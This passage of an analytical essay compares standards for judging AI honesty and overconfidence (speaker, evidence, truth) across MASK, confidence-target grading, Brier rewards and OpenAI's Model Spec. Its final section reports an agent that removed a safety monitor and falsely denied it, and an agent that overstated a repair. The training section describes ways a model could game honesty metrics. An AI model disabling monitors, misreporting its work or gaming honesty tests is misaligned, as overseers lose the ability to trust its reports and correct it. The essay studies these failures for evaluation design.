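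MASK can't detect the kind of overclaim in the tax example. Suppose an assistant, asked neutrally, answers "deductible" 60% of the time. Three independent answers would all agree only 28% of the time. When they disagree, the assistant has "no belief" under MASK's rules, so nothing it tells the taxpayer can count as a lie. If all three answers are "deductible", the assistant counts as having a full belief, and its flat reply matches that belief.

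How strongly a claim is worded also makes little difference. The judging model treats "some people say" as no answer and "all scientific evidence indicates" as a clear one, so a model could move from a plain yes to the stronger phrase under pressure and still count as honest. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that never gave a clear answer would get a perfect honesty score. Ren and colleagues separately report how often models were openly honest, and no model was openly honest more than 46% of the time.

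A graded version of MASK could measure a model's confidence under neutral questioning and compare it with the confidence its wording conveys under pressure. This would require choosing among measures of model confidence, which often give different results.

### Grading against correct answers

Ordinary accuracy benchmarks apply the truth standard. They usually give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this grading a model should never decline to answer, because any guess has some chance of scoring. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way. They also asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

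Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is above t. The table applies this to tax answers that are right 60% of the time. The last column gives the score that a sincerely overconfident assistant, with a credence of 0.95 in each answer, would expect.

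| Confidence target | Deduction for a wrong answer | Actual average score | Score the overconfident assistant expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues print a deduction of 2 for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. An assistant with a credence of 0.60 would decline to answer at the two higher targets. The overconfident assistant would keep answering and lose points, so this grading penalises a fault that MASK was designed not to count.

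Confidence targets still reduce a model's confidence to a decision about whether to answer. With a target of 0.75, the model can use the same words for an answer at 0.76 confidence and one at 0.99. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") are incomplete. Real users also rarely state a target, and the taxpayer didn't state one.

A scoring rule can reward degrees of confidence directly. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Damani and others, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), on training language models to reason about their uncertainty. In one simple design, the model gives an answer and a stated confidence c, and its reward is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score of c. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

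p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)².

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. If its answers are right 60% of the time, stating 0.60 brings an average reward of 0.36, while stating 0.95 brings 0.2375. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.60 in both cases.

This trains the model's numerical confidence, but a taxpayer usually sees only a sentence. A developer would still have to make the sentence convey that number, and models' hedges often don't.

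### Checking claims against documents

Tests of whether a source supports an answer come closest to the evidence standard. An evaluator gives a model a document and a question, then checks whether each claim in the reply follows from the document. The evaluator doesn't need to know what the model believes, and the test can work even if nobody knows the true answer.

Kalai and colleagues distinguish hallucinations that contradict the user's prompt from those that contradict the training data or the outside world. As an example of the first kind, they asked a model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the question contained all the evidence it needed.

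A support test can disagree with an accuracy test. Suppose the evaluator supplies the general tax rule but leaves out an exception that excludes this expense. If the assistant flatly says "deductible", the document supports the claim, but it is false. An assistant that remembers the exception from its training and says "not deductible" is right but fails the support test. Whether an overconfident claim passes depends largely on how strict the evaluator is. If the document says that such expenses are "usually" deductible, a lenient evaluator may accept "deductible" as a fair summary, while a strict one will object to the missing "usually".

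MASK uses documents in this way for one group of examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes them as cases in which private instructions give the model specific facts but encourage it to tell the user something false. MASK has no neutral questions for these examples because the model has already been given the facts, so the evidence is used in place of a separate measure of belief. That is reasonable for a short, plain instruction, but less so for a long file in which the model might overlook or misread a passage.

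### Negligent falsehoods

Four years before MASK, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed in *Truthful AI* (2021) that AI systems should avoid stating falsehoods, a standard that doesn't depend on a model's beliefs. Since evaluators can't always establish what is false, the standard covers "suspected falsehoods", meaning statements that seem too likely to be false. Evans and colleagues would penalise a suspected falsehood only if it was negligent, because they thought it might be unfair to penalise a system for a statement that the AI technology of the time couldn't recognise as potentially false.

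An evaluator can apply this standard with only the statement, the evidence about it and a rough idea of what current systems can do. This is useful because researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs at all. The standard is mainly an evidence standard, though its purpose is to reduce falsehoods. It becomes stricter as technology improves. Missing an obscure tax exception might have been more excusable for an assistant in 2021 than for one that can search the rules today.

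The standard is less suited to claims that are probably true. Evaluators who think an expense is 60% likely to be deductible are unlikely to call "deductible" a suspected falsehood, even though the claim may leave the taxpayer 95% confident. They could make the standard strict enough to rule out a 40% chance of error, but then they would also have to fault an unqualified "deductible" from an assistant whose users treat it as a guess. For questions that evaluators can't settle, a better extension of the standard would compare the confidence a statement conveys with the confidence they think the evidence supports. Evaluators could make this comparison without settling the tax question or knowing what the assistant believes.

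Ren and colleagues made a model's belief testable by defining it as what the model says consistently when asked neutral questions. Kalai and colleagues proposed changing how existing benchmarks score guesses. Developers have also written honesty rules for their models and begun testing whether the models follow them.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, mixed all three standards. Its section "Do not lie" told the assistant not to make intentionally untrue statements and to be forthright about its own knowledge and confidence. These two rules mostly follow the speaker standard. The section also prohibited withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth.

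A separate section, "Express uncertainty", dealt with overconfidence more directly. The assistant was to qualify its answers when a question went beyond its knowledge, its reasoning abilities or the available information. OpenAI's rule of thumb was to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. By that rule, the difference between 0.80 and 0.95 matters only if the taxpayer's cut-off for claiming the expense lies between them.

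Some of OpenAI's examples apply the evidence standard. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the assistant should search the web. Quoting an old census as the current figure is a violation because the figure is probably out of date. Other examples depend on whether the answer is correct. If the assistant correctly recalls a well-known string of code but adds "If I remember correctly", OpenAI counts the hedge as a minor fault. Giving a wrong string with "I believe" is a violation, and giving it without the hedge is a worse one.

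OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes by truth, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one. The ranking alone doesn't determine when the assistant should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. The table compares equal steps between outcomes with the taxpayer's Brier score. It assumes that the taxpayer's credence in what the assistant says is 0.95 after a confident answer, 0.70 after a hedged one and 0.50 after no answer.

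| Outcome, best to worst | Points with equal steps (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 2 | 0.0025 |
| Hedged right answer | 1 | 0.09 |
| No answer | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −1 | 0.49 |
| Confident wrong answer | −2 | 0.9025 |

If the steps in OpenAI's ranking are equal, a confident answer has a higher expected score than a hedged one whenever it is more likely right than wrong, so an assistant that puts its chance of being right at 0.51 would score better by not hedging. Under the Brier score, the confident answer is better only when that chance is above 0.825. OpenAI said its ranking didn't mean the assistant should avoid expressing uncertainty, but a developer who used the ranking as a reward with equal steps would teach the model to avoid hedging.

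The two sections also had different authority. Only an explicit instruction could override the rule against lying, but context alone could override the guidance on uncertainty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults such as truthfulness need the stronger protection because trust depends on them. Overconfidence can damage trust as much as lying does, so a user's brisk tone arguably should not be enough to justify dropping a "probably".

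In October 2026 OpenAI replaced that edition with a version organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to an earlier one in philosophy and in practice.

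Being truthful about one's own uncertainty is the speaker standard again, and a sincerely overconfident assistant could meet it, since it has no uncertainty to report. Being truthful about what the model knows is more demanding because, on the usual view, nobody can know something that is false or that they have no good grounds to believe. If a flat answer presents the assistant as knowing that the expense is deductible, the answer isn't truthful about what the assistant knows unless the assistant has good grounds for that belief.

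How OpenAI measures compliance may matter more than the Spec's wording. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of 596 prompts, run before the October revision. A grading model reads the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what would count as compliance, then scores the response from 1 to 7. The researchers take the median of five scores and count 6 or 7 as compliant. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

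The inputs Guo and Wolfe list for the grader don't include any measure of the tested model's confidence. When the grader applies a rule about being forthright with one's confidence, it therefore ends up judging whether the answer sounds too sure for the question, which is closer to the evidence standard. The prompts cover 225 clauses, with fewer than three prompts per clause on average. That is enough to spot a flat refusal to hedge, but far too few to measure how often a model's confident answers are wrong.

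### What training for each standard would reward

A standard that works well for judging a finished model can fail as a training target, because training reinforces whatever behavior earns the reward most easily. In the earlier example, the assistant flatly tells a taxpayer that an expense is deductible when its own credence is 0.60 and the evidence supports the same credence.

A developer who trained the assistant only to meet the speaker standard would hope that it learned to say "probably", but it could also meet the standard by becoming more confident. If training raises its credence from 0.60 to 0.95 on unchanged evidence, the expected change in the taxpayer's Brier score, calculated from that credence, goes from +0.1125 to −0.2025. A claim that failed the standard now passes, although the taxpayer hears the same words and is as likely as before to be wrong. An assistant could also pass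 MASK more crudely, by giving inconsistent answers to the neutral questions and so having no belief to contradict.

The developer could block this by measuring the assistant's credence before training and using that figure as the baseline, but this would also penalise an assistant that has since learned the relevant tax rule and now has good reason for a credence of 0.95. To separate learning from inflation, the developer has to apply the evidence standard and check whether the assistant's evidence improved. It is more practical to keep a truth-based reward alongside the speaker standard. Under the Brier reward described earlier, an assistant that inflates its credence and reports the inflated figure loses about a third of its average reward, so it no longer gains by inflating.

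Training only on whether claims are true has the opposite weakness, because each verdict rewards luck. The flat reply earns a good mark in the 60% of cases where the expense is deductible, and the developer can't tell from any one case whether the assistant should have been so sure. Over the many verdicts in training, though, luck largely averages out. With a suitable scoring rule, the assistant then does best by being exactly as confident as its record justifies.

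The choice of rule matters because a reward based on plain distance, like Abdulhai and colleagues' measure, would train an uncertain assistant to overclaim.

Averaging also works only for questions whose answers somebody eventually learns. Developers have many exam questions with answer keys, but few records of how individual tax questions turned out. An assistant might learn to be careful on questions that look like exam questions and remain overconfident on others.

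Under the evidence standard, the reward depends on what the judge considers good support. One judge might think the rules support a credence of 0.95 and pass the flat reply, while another might think they support only 0.60 and fail it. If the judges are ordinary users, the assistant may learn to pad its answers, since longer explanations made participants more confident in a study by Steyvers and colleagues. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also lists human raters' preference for responses that agree with them as one explanation of hallucination. Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem, since Kalai and colleagues warn that model graders sometimes mark incorrect bluffs as right.

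The best answer is for the developer to check the judges' calibration on questions with known answers, then use those who do well to judge questions whose answers aren't known. A judge who is reliable about settled questions may not be as reliable about open ones, but this is much better than trusting a judge whose ratings nobody has compared with the facts.

Each of these replies relies on another standard. A developer who trains on only one of the three standards should expect the model to learn to make claims that pass that standard but fail another.

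### An agent's report on its own work

AI agents, which carry out tasks, also make claims about what they have done. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which an agent took out a safety monitor and afterwards falsely denied it. That denial overstated how safely the agent had worked. ABC News reported that the agent had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

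To apply the truth standard, an investigator needs to know whether the monitor was still in place and what the agent's overseer believed before and after the denial. System records can settle the first point. The second matters because the worsening test has a gap. If the monitor was gone but the overseer had always been certain it was running, the denial passes the test because it didn't move them any further from the truth.

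The evidence standard requires a record of what the agent could consult when it answered. If the command that removed the monitor was still in its working text, the agent had overwhelming evidence against its denial. But software sometimes cuts the earliest part of a long session. If the command had been cut, the agent should have said that it couldn't tell, and a flat denial would still have claimed too much because the agent lacked the evidence to support it.

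An investigator using the speaker standard has to find out whether the agent believed it had removed the monitor, which the records can't show directly. The investigator could copy the session and ask again without whatever pressure led to the denial. When Ren and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4o, its answers about whether it had lied matched their own labels 83.6% of the time. An admission would be good evidence that the agent had lied. A second denial would be harder to interpret, because the agent could be repeating a lie or could have misunderstood what its command did.

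Most overstatements of completed work are less stark. Suppose an agent repairs a program, runs a third of the tests and reports that the fault is fixed. Running the remaining tests would show whether the report is true, and the log shows how little evidence the agent had. Neither would show how confident the agent was. For someone deciding whether to install the program, the log is more useful than the remaining tests or the agent's confidence, because it is available before anything goes wrong.
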